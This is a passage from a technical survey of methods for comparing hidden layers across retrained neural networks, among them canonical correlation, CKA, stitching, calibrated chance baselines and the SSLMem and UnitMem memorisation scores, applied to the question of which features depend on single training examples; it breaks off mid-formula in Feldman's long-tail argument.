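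where $h_i$ is $Xw_i$ scaled to length 1. In their artificial test, the plain mean fell sharply as they added unshared noise to two networks, while the projection-weighted score stayed fairly steady. The weights come from the first network only, so exchanging the two changes the score. We should put the reference run first, since its features are the ones under test.

Canonical correlation needs more inputs than neurons, and preferably many more. With at least as many neurons as inputs, a weighted sum of the neurons can usually reproduce any list of values, one per input, so the neurons appear to match anything. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that every measure which ignores all invertible linear transformations has this problem. The problem starts well before that limit. Predicting pure noise from 512 unrelated neurons over 1,000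 inputs gives an average $R^2$ of about 0.51 on those inputs. We should therefore fit the weights on one set of inputs and compute the score on another.

A variant called singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, which reduces the number of inputs needed. This is a drawback for this test, because a feature that responds to one photograph in 50,000 has very little variance and may be among the first discarded.

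### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, is stricter than canonical correlation. It ignores rotations and a change in the overall scale, but not the stretching of some directions relative to others. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

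where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. It also equals the overlap between two tables of similarities between inputs, one for each network. CKA is therefore high when the two networks agree on which inputs are alike, whatever axes they use.

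Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and projection-weighted canonical correlation 11.1%, about the rate expected from guessing. The gap was much smaller in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well. Matching layers is also easier than checking whether each feature in a layer also appears in the other copy.

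The table shows the difference in two more small examples. $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated features, and the numbers in brackets are their standard deviations.

| Reference run | Counterfactual run | Mean one-to-one correlation | Mean canonical correlation | Projection-weighted | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (1), $b$ (1) | the same, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ (10), $b$ (1) | $a$ (10), $c$ (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
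| $a$ (10), $b$ (1) | $a$ (1), $b$ (10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

A layer's CKA score can't replace scores for its individual features. In the second row, feature $b$ has disappeared from the counterfactual run and an unrelated feature has taken its place, yet CKA stays close to 1 because it gives so much weight to directions with high variance. If $b$ were the one-dog feature, we would miss its disappearance by looking only at CKA. In the third row, every neuron has a perfect match and only the scales differ, but CKA is almost zero.

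*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) makes similar criticisms of CKA, citing findings that it can change substantially while a network's behaviour stays the same, and that high-variance directions can dominate it even when the task depends on other directions. In defence of CKA, the paper also cites a result showing that CKA and canonical correlation can be interpreted as the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks over a range of tasks.

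Raju's own measure, geometric stability, differs from feature stability despite the similar name. It randomly splits the neurons in one layer of a trained network into two halves and computes the distances between all pairs of inputs within each half. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over many splits. Because the network is not retrained, the score is evidence about how redundantly the layer stores information, not about what would happen if the training data changed. A network that had copied the one-dog feature into every neuron could be geometrically very stable, yet the feature would still vanish if the photograph were removed from the training data. The measure also depends on the choice of axes. In one demonstration, a rotation reduced it from 0.903 to nearly zero while CKA stayed at 1.

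### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. We take the layers of network $B$ up to layer $\ell$, feed their output through a small trainable connector $s$, and pass the result to the layers of network $A$ above $\ell$. Both networks stay frozen, and only the connector learns. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal{L}(A),$$

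where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate or loss and $\circ$ means that the output of the part on the right goes into the part on the left. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, train the connector on the training set and measure the penalty on the test set. In image networks the connector is a linear map applied at each position in the picture.

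A penalty of 3 percentage points means that accuracy falls by 3 points when a network uses the other network's early layers. Stitching also ignores directions that the later layers don't use. Adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA, as Bansal and colleagues note, but a connector can discard them. However, stitching requires a training run for every pair of networks and every layer.

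Bansal and colleagues found that image networks trained from different starting weights could be stitched together at any layer with little loss, as could networks trained on entirely separate pictures. CKA between networks with different starting weights varied with the architecture and could be close to zero. On this evidence, either the useful features are far more stable than the other measures suggest, or stitching is too easy a test.

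Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, make a strong case that stitching is too easy a test of whether two networks share features. They trained one network to recognise background colours in pictures without digits, and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then used a trained connector to join the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, with each colour standing for one digit. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on the colour pictures, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on its own task. They also replaced the early layers with ten clusters of random noise, one for each class, and still achieved full compatibility, because the connector only has to turn each cluster into something that the later layers assign to the right class. A failed stitch isn't conclusive either, because training may have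 failed to find a connector that works.

Stitching performance alone may not show whether a feature is stable, because the connector can make up for the feature's loss. The stitch may work perfectly if the counterfactual network separates the classes by other means. One remedy is direct matching, which trains the connector, without labels, to reproduce the activations that network $A$ would have had at layer $\ell$. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends it as a compromise between structural and functional measures. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, think it is too strict because it penalises mismatches in directions that the later layers ignore.

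Their alternative is to train the connector on different inputs. Starting from random noise, they adjust a picture until network $B$'s early layers respond to it almost as they do to a real training picture. The adjusted picture need not contain a digit, because a network that relies on colour responds the same way to a red digit as to that shade of red alone. They train the connector on these pictures to reproduce network $A$'s behaviour, then test it on real ones. If the two networks rely on different cues, stitching should now fail. In their experiments, this method gave more sensible results for networks known to use different information.

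### Which inputs to compare on

Similarity measures also depend on the inputs we choose. Networks that fit the same training set give nearly the same outputs on it, even if they compute them differently. Morcos and colleagues found that the output layers of networks trained on random labels looked almost identical on training images but not on test images. Held-out inputs are therefore the better default for features that many examples share.

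Held-out pictures are a poor choice for scoring features that depend on a few examples. The one-dog feature barely activates on any held-out picture, so its correlations there are mostly noise. After swapping part of the training set, we should compute the score separately on pictures that both runs trained on, those that only the reference run trained on, and those that neither did. A feature that matches well on the first and third groups but not on the second probably contains something memorised.

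The second group may be small, which would inflate most of these scores. One solution is to find the matching on the large held-out set and apply it unchanged to the removed pictures.

### The chance baseline

A match is evidence of stability only if it is better than the best match expected by chance. Suppose we look for a neuron's best partner among 512 candidates using 100 inputs. Even if none of the candidates is related to the neuron, their correlations with it will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest will typically be about 0.3. With 10,000 inputs, the highest would be about 0.03.

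*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of such inflation. The first is the width of the layers. For unrelated layers with $d$ neurons each, compared on $n$ inputs, CKA has a baseline that grows roughly as $d/n$ while $d$ is much smaller than $n$. If the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the baseline is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.34 for 512 neurons and 1,000 inputs. The second source is selection, because the highest score among $M$ comparisons tends to rise with $M$. Width inflates neighbour-based measures much less. One such measure finds each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and computes the share that the two networks have in common, which averages $k/(n-1)$ by chance.

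Their remedy works with any measure:

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activations in one network line up with those of a random input in the other. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat this $K$ times. They use 200 shuffles.
4. Calculate the $p$-value, which is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$, plus one, divided by $K+1$.
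5. Pool the observed and shuffled scores, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the score that about 95% of them do not exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With an observed score of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.5. If the analysis includes a search, such as picking the best partner or the best layer, we must repeat the search after every shuffle, using the same shuffle for all the neurons and layers of a network. The rows must also be interchangeable, so when each position in a picture has its own row, we should shuffle whole pictures.

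Calibration can overturn a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between the neighbour measure and capability stayed near 0.85.

Some corrections are also specific to CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that unrelated random activations received high CKA scores when dimensions far outnumbered inputs, and that a debiased version largely removed the effect. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that when we record only some of the neurons, a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned networks. This matters more for brain recordings than for artificial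 networks, where we can usually record every neuron. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one.

Shuffling only tests whether the two networks' features are related at all. Two untrained networks would pass this test too, because they receive the same pictures and similar pictures produce similar activations. Regression is especially prone to this problem because it may recover a feature from a network that never learned to compute it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) therefore repeats its matching of neurons across language models with shuffled inputs and again with untrained networks.

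With both controls, we still need to compare against repeat runs on the original data to account for seed noise. This comparison also cancels much of the inflation, because both sets of scores are computed on layers of the same width with the same number of inputs.

### Whether the later layers use the feature

A feature can reappear in every run without affecting any network's answers. To test whether it matters in the reference run, we can ablate it by holding it at its average value, so that it no longer varies with the input. We then measure how much the loss rises. Doing the same to its match in a counterfactual run shows whether the two features play the same role.

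Ablations may not carry over between matched features, even when the features' activations agree closely. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In one layer of an image model, 208 of 512 strong matches failed a test of whether ablations carried over from one feature to the other. None of 4,608 randomly matched pairs passed, so chance does not explain the successes.

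If two neurons carry the same information, ablating either one alone may do little harm, even though ablating both would be harmful. When several features have similar activations, we should ablate them as a group before concluding that the network doesn't need them. An unstable feature deserves the most attention when removing it clearly raises the loss.

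## What layer comparisons show about generalising and memorising networks

Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, so they can be used to test whether comparing hidden layers across runs reveals memorisation. If it does, the comparison should distinguish these networks from networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues made this comparison in 2018, using the projection-weighted canonical correlation described in the previous section.

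### True labels against shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five networks on CIFAR-10. All ten had the same architecture, but the networks within each group started from different random weights. One group trained on the true labels. The other trained on labels that had been shuffled once, so all five networks had to learn the same wrong answers. Every network reached a training loss close to zero. The researchers then measured the distance at each layer between pairs of networks, both within each group and across the two groups. They defined distance as 1 minus the projection-weighted correlation on the training pictures.

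In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally similar. Morcos and colleagues suggest that these layers detect edges and other simple patterns, which a network needs whatever the labels are. In the later layers, the true-label networks were much more alike than the random-label networks, although the distance between them was still well above zero. Two random-label networks were as far from each other as either was from a true-label network, even though they had learned the same labels.

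This fits the idea that shared patterns in the data constrain the later layers. Without such patterns, a network can memorise the same list of answers in many ways, and the seed determines which one it finds. But all the networks in a group trained on the same data, so the experiment measured seed noise and did not test how the hidden layers would change if some training examples were different.

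The result is also an extreme case of seed noise making a data effect near zero. If we treat the true and shuffled labels as two versions of the data, the data effect for the later layers of the random-label networks is about zero, even though these networks' answers depend entirely on their labels.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found a similar contrast in networks' predictions. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10's true labels, and another 20 on a fixed set of random labels. The random-label networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they grew more confident as training went on but disagreed more with one another. Different networks' labels for the same new picture were spread evenly over the ten classes. This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network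 uses the same measure of similarity and gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, because the networks would then agree on new pictures too. This experiment also changed only the seed, and it did not examine hidden layers.

### Similarity between runs as a predictor of accuracy

In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on the true labels at different widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of neurons per layer. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate on new pictures. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Because they had computed the distances on training pictures, they suggested that test accuracy might be predictable without a validation set (labelled examples held back from training).

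Width varied along with accuracy, and greater width may make networks more alike for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Morcos and colleagues point to a theoretical result that treats each neuron in an extremely wide network as a draw from the same random process, in which case the distance should shrink to zero as the layer grows. To avoid the inflated scores that wide layers tend to get, they compared a random 128 neurons from the final layer of every network, but this corrects only the measurement and not any real effect of width on similarity. Testing whether similarity predicts accuracy in its own right would require keeping the width fixed and varying the accuracy by other means, such as the amount of training data.

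Their third experiment kept the width fixed, and its result is less encouraging. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates and starting weights, and compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates. All 200 had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, so networks can generalise about equally well with quite different hidden layers.

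*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs of networks with different training histories. The two networks in each pair then went through 50,000 identical updates, after which their average accuracies were 98.48% and 98.32% and they disagreed on 2.93% of predictions. But their hidden layers had not become more similar. The difference score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, although five pairs are too few to establish that it was still rising. These results suggest that a low similarity score is a reason to examine a network more closely, but a poor basis for predicting its accuracy.

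### Why retraining only the last layer misses memorisation

Retraining the hidden layers takes most of the compute in a counterfactual run, and *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* tests whether this step can be skipped. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 training set and recorded its last hidden layer's activations for every picture. They then trained 4,000 new final layers on these fixed activations, each using a random 70% of the pictures, and calculated memorisation scores with the subset estimator. The final layer had more than 200,000 weights, so it could plausibly have done much of the memorising by itself.

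This shortcut is far faster than full retraining, but it misses nearly all the memorised pictures, which make up more than a third of the training set.

To see why, suppose that the network has memorised an unusual photograph of a bee. We leave the photograph out when we train a new final layer, but the hidden layers have already trained on it. They have learned to give it activations close to those of other bee pictures, so the new final layer labels it correctly whether or not it trained on it, and the memorisation score is close to zero. The score measures the effect of leaving the photograph out of the final layer's training, when we wanted to know the effect of leaving it out of the whole network's training.

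The same problem affected accuracy on new pictures. The new final layers were trained on only 70% of the data but averaged 75.8%, almost the same as the original network and well above the 72.3% of whole networks trained on 70%. They did so well because the frozen layers had already learned from the other 30%. The shortcut also gave poor estimates of which training pictures help with which test pictures. It found 457 pairs with high estimated influence, but Feldman and Zhang could see no resemblance between the two pictures in most of them.

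If a test of hidden features freezes the hidden layers, every feature in them stays the same and will look perfectly stable, including features that exist only because of one photograph.

### Which layers memorise

Feldman and Zhang's result places most of the memorising somewhere before the final layer but doesn't show where. A common view is that early layers learn general features and the last few layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They mislabelled 10% of the training pictures, then trained image networks until they had fitted nearly all of them.

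In one experiment they reset a single layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must already have held the necessary information. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut therefore fails at other depths for much the same reason: the frozen layers can usually supply what the network has memorised.

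This inference works in only one direction. If the network stops giving the wrong labels after a layer is retrained, that layer may have been essential to memorising them, or the retraining may have found a different solution that happens to fit only the correct labels. In one network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled pictures passed 70% while a layer was retraining but ended below 10%.

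Maini and colleagues also looked for the individual neurons involved. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they switched off the most important channels for a given picture, one at a time, until the network's answer changed. (A channel is the output of one filter over the whole picture.) This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were scattered over several layers, which tended to be the same for both kinds of picture.

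They could, however, force the memorising into chosen neurons. In every layer they kept some neurons active for all examples and let each example switch on its own small selection of the others. When they turned off these example-specific neurons after training, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the newly misclassified pictures were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. So training can be set up to largely separate memorising features from generalising ones, but we can't assume that ordinary training does this.

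Memorisation is similarly spread over layers in text classifiers. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. For each model, they also trained a counterfactual twin with the same seed on the original labels. They then replaced layers of the first model with the corresponding layers of the twin and counted how many wrong labels the model forgot. Replacing or retraining any single layer usually had little effect. In the two tasks they describe in detail, removing all the memorised labels required changing between seven and ten of the 12 layers.

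The layers that mattered most differed between tasks. Early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the very first layers and some middle ones mattered most for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Across all 12 tasks, deeper layers mattered more when the model generalised better to new data.

Dankers and Titov also checked their methods on models in which they had let only two known layers learn the task with wrong labels. Swapping and retraining layers nearly always identified one of the two as the most important. Two methods that need less computation, based on gradients and on classifiers trained to read the hidden layers, did so slightly more than 60% of the time. Swapping and retraining had an advantage here because the check worked by freezing whole layers.

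These results may seem to conflict with the finding that random-label networks diverge mainly in their later layers, and more recent work on true labels also points to the later layers. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image Transformer on the correct ImageNet labels and gave each training picture an additional random label. A separate one-layer classifier tried to predict the random labels from the network's activations, without affecting the network's training. It got almost none of them right after the first layer, but its accuracy was high in the later layers, and the standard version near the network's output reached about 70%. The later activations therefore distinguish many individual training pictures well enough for a simple classifier to attach arbitrary labels to them.

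But a late layer's activations depend on all the layers before it. Suppose each of ten layers moves a mislabelled picture a tenth of the way towards its wrong class. A comparison of activations will show a large effect only near the end, although every layer has contributed equally. Dankers and Titov found this kind of gradual shift in their models. Comparing activations therefore shows where memorisation becomes visible, while resetting or swapping layers is a better guide to which weights produce it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes the evidence on where memorisation happens as inconclusive, because it varies with task and architecture. If a late layer is unstable, we should examine the layers before it too.

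### True classes inside networks that have fitted wrong labels

A network that has fitted wrong labels may still have learned a good deal about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks after replacing a share of the labels at random. They then classified new pictures using the activations of a hidden layer instead of the network's own output:

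1. For each label, collect the layer's activations on all the training pictures that carry that label, whether it is right or wrong.
2. Find the main directions in which these activations vary, keeping enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. Together they form a subspace for that label.
3. Give a new picture the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the picture's activations.

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this procedure on eight combinations of network and dataset, each with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of labels replaced. The best hidden layer beat the network's own output in 31 of these 32 cases. With 80% of labels replaced, a network trained on handwritten digits classified only 34% of new digits correctly, but the procedure classified more than 80% correctly when applied to the network's later layers. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about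 75%.

This is possible partly because the true class is still by far the largest group under each label, so a method that summarises thousands of pictures can pick it out. When we replace 80% of the labels with random ones from ten classes, some of the replacements are correct by chance, so 28% of the pictures labelled "7" really are sevens, while each of the other nine digits makes up only 8%. The network's own output is less reliable because training has also forced it to fit every wrong label.

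When all the labels are replaced, there is no such majority, so Ketha and Ramaswamy built the subspaces from the true labels, which the network was never trained on. The procedure reached 95% accuracy for digits and 69% for clothing, but only 4% for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

These figures need a comparison with untrained networks, because the pictures contain information about their classes and even random layers pass some of it on. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found that the procedure performed well above chance before any training. In some early layers of one network trained with heavily corrupted labels, its accuracy before training was higher than the network's own accuracy ever was. Training does seem to have improved on the untrained result in most of the other networks. Early in training, accuracy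 from the hidden layers rose along with the network's own accuracy. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels, while accuracy from the best layers usually fell less.

The 2026 paper also introduced a simpler version of the procedure, which uses one direction per class instead of a subspace. Replacing the final layer's weights with these directions improved accuracy on new pictures in many networks, without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern architecture tested.

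Replacing the final layer can undo much of the damage, even though Feldman and Zhang found that most of the memorising happens before it, because a hidden layer can carry information about both the true class and the individual picture. What we recover depends on how we read the layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained an ordinary linear classifier on the hidden layers, using the corrupted labels. In most networks, its accuracy fell along with the network's own at one or two layers. The method with one direction per class isn't optimised to classify every training picture correctly. When many labels were wrong, it nearly always did better than the ordinary classifier late in training.

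Some of what random-label networks learn doesn't depend on the labels. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a network on one set of random labels and then on another. After the first five or so passes through the data, each further pass in the first round saved about one pass in the second, and this held roughly even when the two rounds used different pictures. When they kept only the final layer from the first round, the benefit came entirely from its larger weights. When they kept only the convolutional layers, which make up the rest of the network, the benefit remained even after they scaled the weights back to their original size, so these layers had learned something useful for fitting other labels and other pictures.

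So some features of a random-label network may be stable and reappear in every run. An average over the whole layer can hide them among the features used for memorising.

### Retraining on altered data

Few studies retrain networks on altered data and then compare their hidden layers. Mehrer and colleagues did so with separate sets of pictures, and Bansal and colleagues did so using stitching, but neither experiment was designed to detect memorisation. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic study in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of networks and varied the share of training examples that each pair had in common. The networks included image classifiers, an image generator and small language models, with ten seeds for images and six for text. Similarity rose with the amount of shared data in nearly all cases.

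This is direct evidence that a network's hidden layers depend on which examples it trained on, as well as on the source of those examples. But the main results give one CKA score for the output of the network's main body, so they don't show which layers or features changed. The study also didn't compare networks that generalise with ones that memorise.

The missing experiment would repeat Morcos and colleagues' comparison with several versions of the training set as well as several seeds. Attri and Guth trained their 20 true-label networks in 52 minutes on one GPU and their 20 random-label networks in 91 minutes. At that speed, training 32 networks, with four versions of the data and four seeds for each kind of label, would take about two hours. Seed noise is so large in the later layers of random-label networks that a score for the whole layer might not reveal any effect of changing the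 data, so the experiment should score individual features as well.

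## Features that depend on a single training example

Matching is least reliable for a feature that depends on a single photograph, because that photograph may be the only input that activates it. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) avoids matching by using SSLMem, a measure that estimates how much training on an image changes the way a network processes it. SSLMem needs no labels.

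### Comparing altered views of one image

SSLMem is meant for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. Many such methods crop, recolour or mask each image to make several views, and train the network, directly or indirectly, to produce similar activations for all views of the same image. People then use features from the trained network, called an encoder, for other tasks.

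An encoder may group the views of an image tightly because it has memorised the image, or just because the image is easy. To tell these apart, we need a second encoder that trained without the image. Let $f$ be an encoder trained on the full set $S$, $g$ an encoder trained without image $x$, and $x'$ and $x''$ two random views of $x$. The score is

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus x})}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\lVert g(x')-g(x'')\rVert\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{f\leftarrow A(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\lVert f(x')-f(x'')\rVert .$$

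If the views are 0.9 apart on average in $g$ and 0.3 apart in $f$, the score is 0.6. For an easy image, both distances might be 0.3, which gives a score of zero.

Each distance is between two outputs of the same encoder, so we don't have to match neurons in $f$ to neurons in $g$. Renumbering the neurons or rotating the axes leaves the distances unchanged. Changing the scale would change them, so Wang and colleagues first scale every output to length 1. But the score describes the whole output, so it can't show which feature depends on the image.

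The score should be highest for unusual images. A close crop of an ordinary red car looks much like crops of other red cars, so an encoder that never saw this car still learns to group its views. The views of an unusual image don't overlap with those of any other image, so the encoder learns to group them only if it trains on that image.

Training separate encoders for every image would cost too much, so the experiments score thousands of images at once. On CIFAR-10, both encoders trained on the same 40,000 images. The first also trained on 5,000 candidates, the images to be scored, and the second on 5,000 substitutes. Without substitutes, the second encoder grouped views less tightly in general, which would have inflated the candidates' scores. The researchers also scored 5,000 test images that neither encoder had seen, and scaled all scores to lie between −1 and 1. For an encoder trained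 to fill in hidden parts of pictures, the averages were:

| Images | In the first encoder's training set | In the second encoder's training set | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | yes | no | 0.307 |
| Substitutes | no | yes | −0.312 |
| Shared images | yes | yes | −0.001 |
| Test images | no | no | 0.100 |

The images in the last row, which neither encoder had seen, should also average about zero, because the two encoders trained in the same way on equally many images. Their average is 0.100, a third of the candidates' average, so a score of 0.1 for a single image is weak evidence of memorisation. The averages for the candidates and substitutes are stronger evidence, because they are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, whereas a general advantage of one encoder would have shifted both in the same direction.

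Average scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.307 to 0.339 across training methods, and halving the number of candidates made little difference. Scores kept rising after the training loss and accuracy levelled off, so a counterfactual run needs to be as long as the reference run, even if a shorter one would reach the same accuracy.

The highest-scoring images were mostly atypical, but different encoders agreed only loosely on how to rank them. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.21 and 0.26 for pairs of self-supervised encoders and between 0.07 and 0.11 for self-supervised networks paired with supervised ones. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the scores. To know how much, we would need to compare the rankings from two repeats of the same method.

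The researchers also compared SSLMem, which tests a network's hidden layers, with the memorisation score based on a network's output, using the same pair of supervised networks for both. The two measures shared 44% of their 200 highest-scoring images out of 5,000, compared with 4% expected by chance. They find many of the same memorised examples, but neither can replace the other.

### From layers to single units

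Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, apply the same comparison to every layer. Let $d_f$ and $d_g$ be the average distances between an image's views at layer $\ell$ of the two encoders. LayerMem is the average over images of

$$\frac{d_g-d_f}{d_g+d_f}.$$

A score of 0.5 for an image means its views are three times as far apart in the encoder trained without it as in the encoder trained with it. A second measure, ΔLayerMem, subtracts the previous layer's score to isolate what each layer adds.

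In a small image encoder with eight convolutional layers, LayerMem rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth, with each layer after the first adding between 0.027 and 0.034. For the 50 most memorised images, it rose from 0.144 to 0.817, with every layer contributing. This fits the evidence from resetting and swapping layers that memorisation is spread through a network. However, the researchers chose the 50 images by their SSLMem scores, which come from the encoder's output. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores would inflate the last layers' LayerMem scores most.

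Which images count as memorised also depends on the layer. The seventh and eighth layers shared 94 of their 100 most memorised images, but the first and eighth shared only 16. A score from the encoder's output is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature in an early layer depends on a particular image.

UnitMem goes down to single units, where a unit is a neuron or a convolutional channel. It reads one trained network and involves no retraining. We average a unit's activation over several views of each training image, and find the image with the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$. If $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean over all the other images, then

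$$\text{UnitMem}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The score runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one image. If the one-dog feature reaches 10 on its photograph and averages 0.1 elsewhere, it scores 0.98. A fur feature that peaks at 10 and averages 4 scores 0.43.

But UnitMem measures how rarely a unit responds strongly, not how stable its feature is when the training data change, so a high score doesn't establish that the unit depends on one image. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of 100 zebra pictures and zero on the other 9,900 pictures in the set. If we leave out one zebra picture, the mean over the rest is about 0.1, so this neuron also scores 0.98, although it would almost certainly reappear if we removed any one zebra picture and retrained the network.

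Some of the paper's evidence does connect the two. In the last convolutional layer, the images that most strongly activated the units with the highest UnitMem scores tended to have high SSLMem scores, which come from retraining. Fine-tuning a single unit on one image also raised its UnitMem score, as expected. But differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the weights, lowered the average UnitMem score while some units still scored high. Those units may respond to rare patterns that several images share.

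Units with high UnitMem scores occurred in every layer, including the first. The researchers also compared UnitMem with ClassMem, which measures selectivity for a whole class instead of a single image. In self-supervised encoders, most units at every depth were more selective for single images than for classes, whereas in supervised networks most units in the later layers were more selective for classes.

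They also switched off 10% of the units in each layer of an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well a simple classifier could use its output. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 53.0% when they chose the units with the highest UnitMem, to about 58.1% when they chose units at random, and to 62.6% when they chose those with the lowest. They take this as a sign that memorising units are useful. Rare-pattern detectors like the zebra neuron may also be useful, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Switching off a unit after training also doesn't show what the network would have learned without the image.

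Later work has applied UnitMem to other architectures. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) studies models that generate pictures piece by piece. It uses absolute activations because the units in those models can take negative values. In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) applied UnitMem to networks trained on sound, images and text together, and found that the image encoder's pattern was closer to that of self-supervised networks than supervised ones.

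Researchers still disagree about whether memorisation can be assigned to particular units in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) places it in a small number of components in the early layers. These components contain 61% of the neurons that an earlier method, NeMo, had linked to memorised images, and 77% of those in the first four layers. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that very different activation patterns can produce the same memorised image, and concludes that such localisation fails in every type of layer. The overlap with NeMo doesn't rule this out, because both methods work prompt by prompt, and a different input might produce the same image through other neurons. An unstable neuron may therefore be only one of several ways a network can reproduce a training example.

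### Why memorising one example can help

Memorising a rare example can help with similar new ones, as with the unusual dog breed mentioned earlier. Feldman's long-tail argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* shows when this happens and how much it helps.

The argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples will contain exactly one example from many of them. Suppose the learner can't predict the label of such an example from the rest of the data. Memorising the label is worthwhile if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, because roughly one more example from it will turn up in the next $n$, but it achieves almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so it has to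 memorise the label in both.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen training examples the model gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

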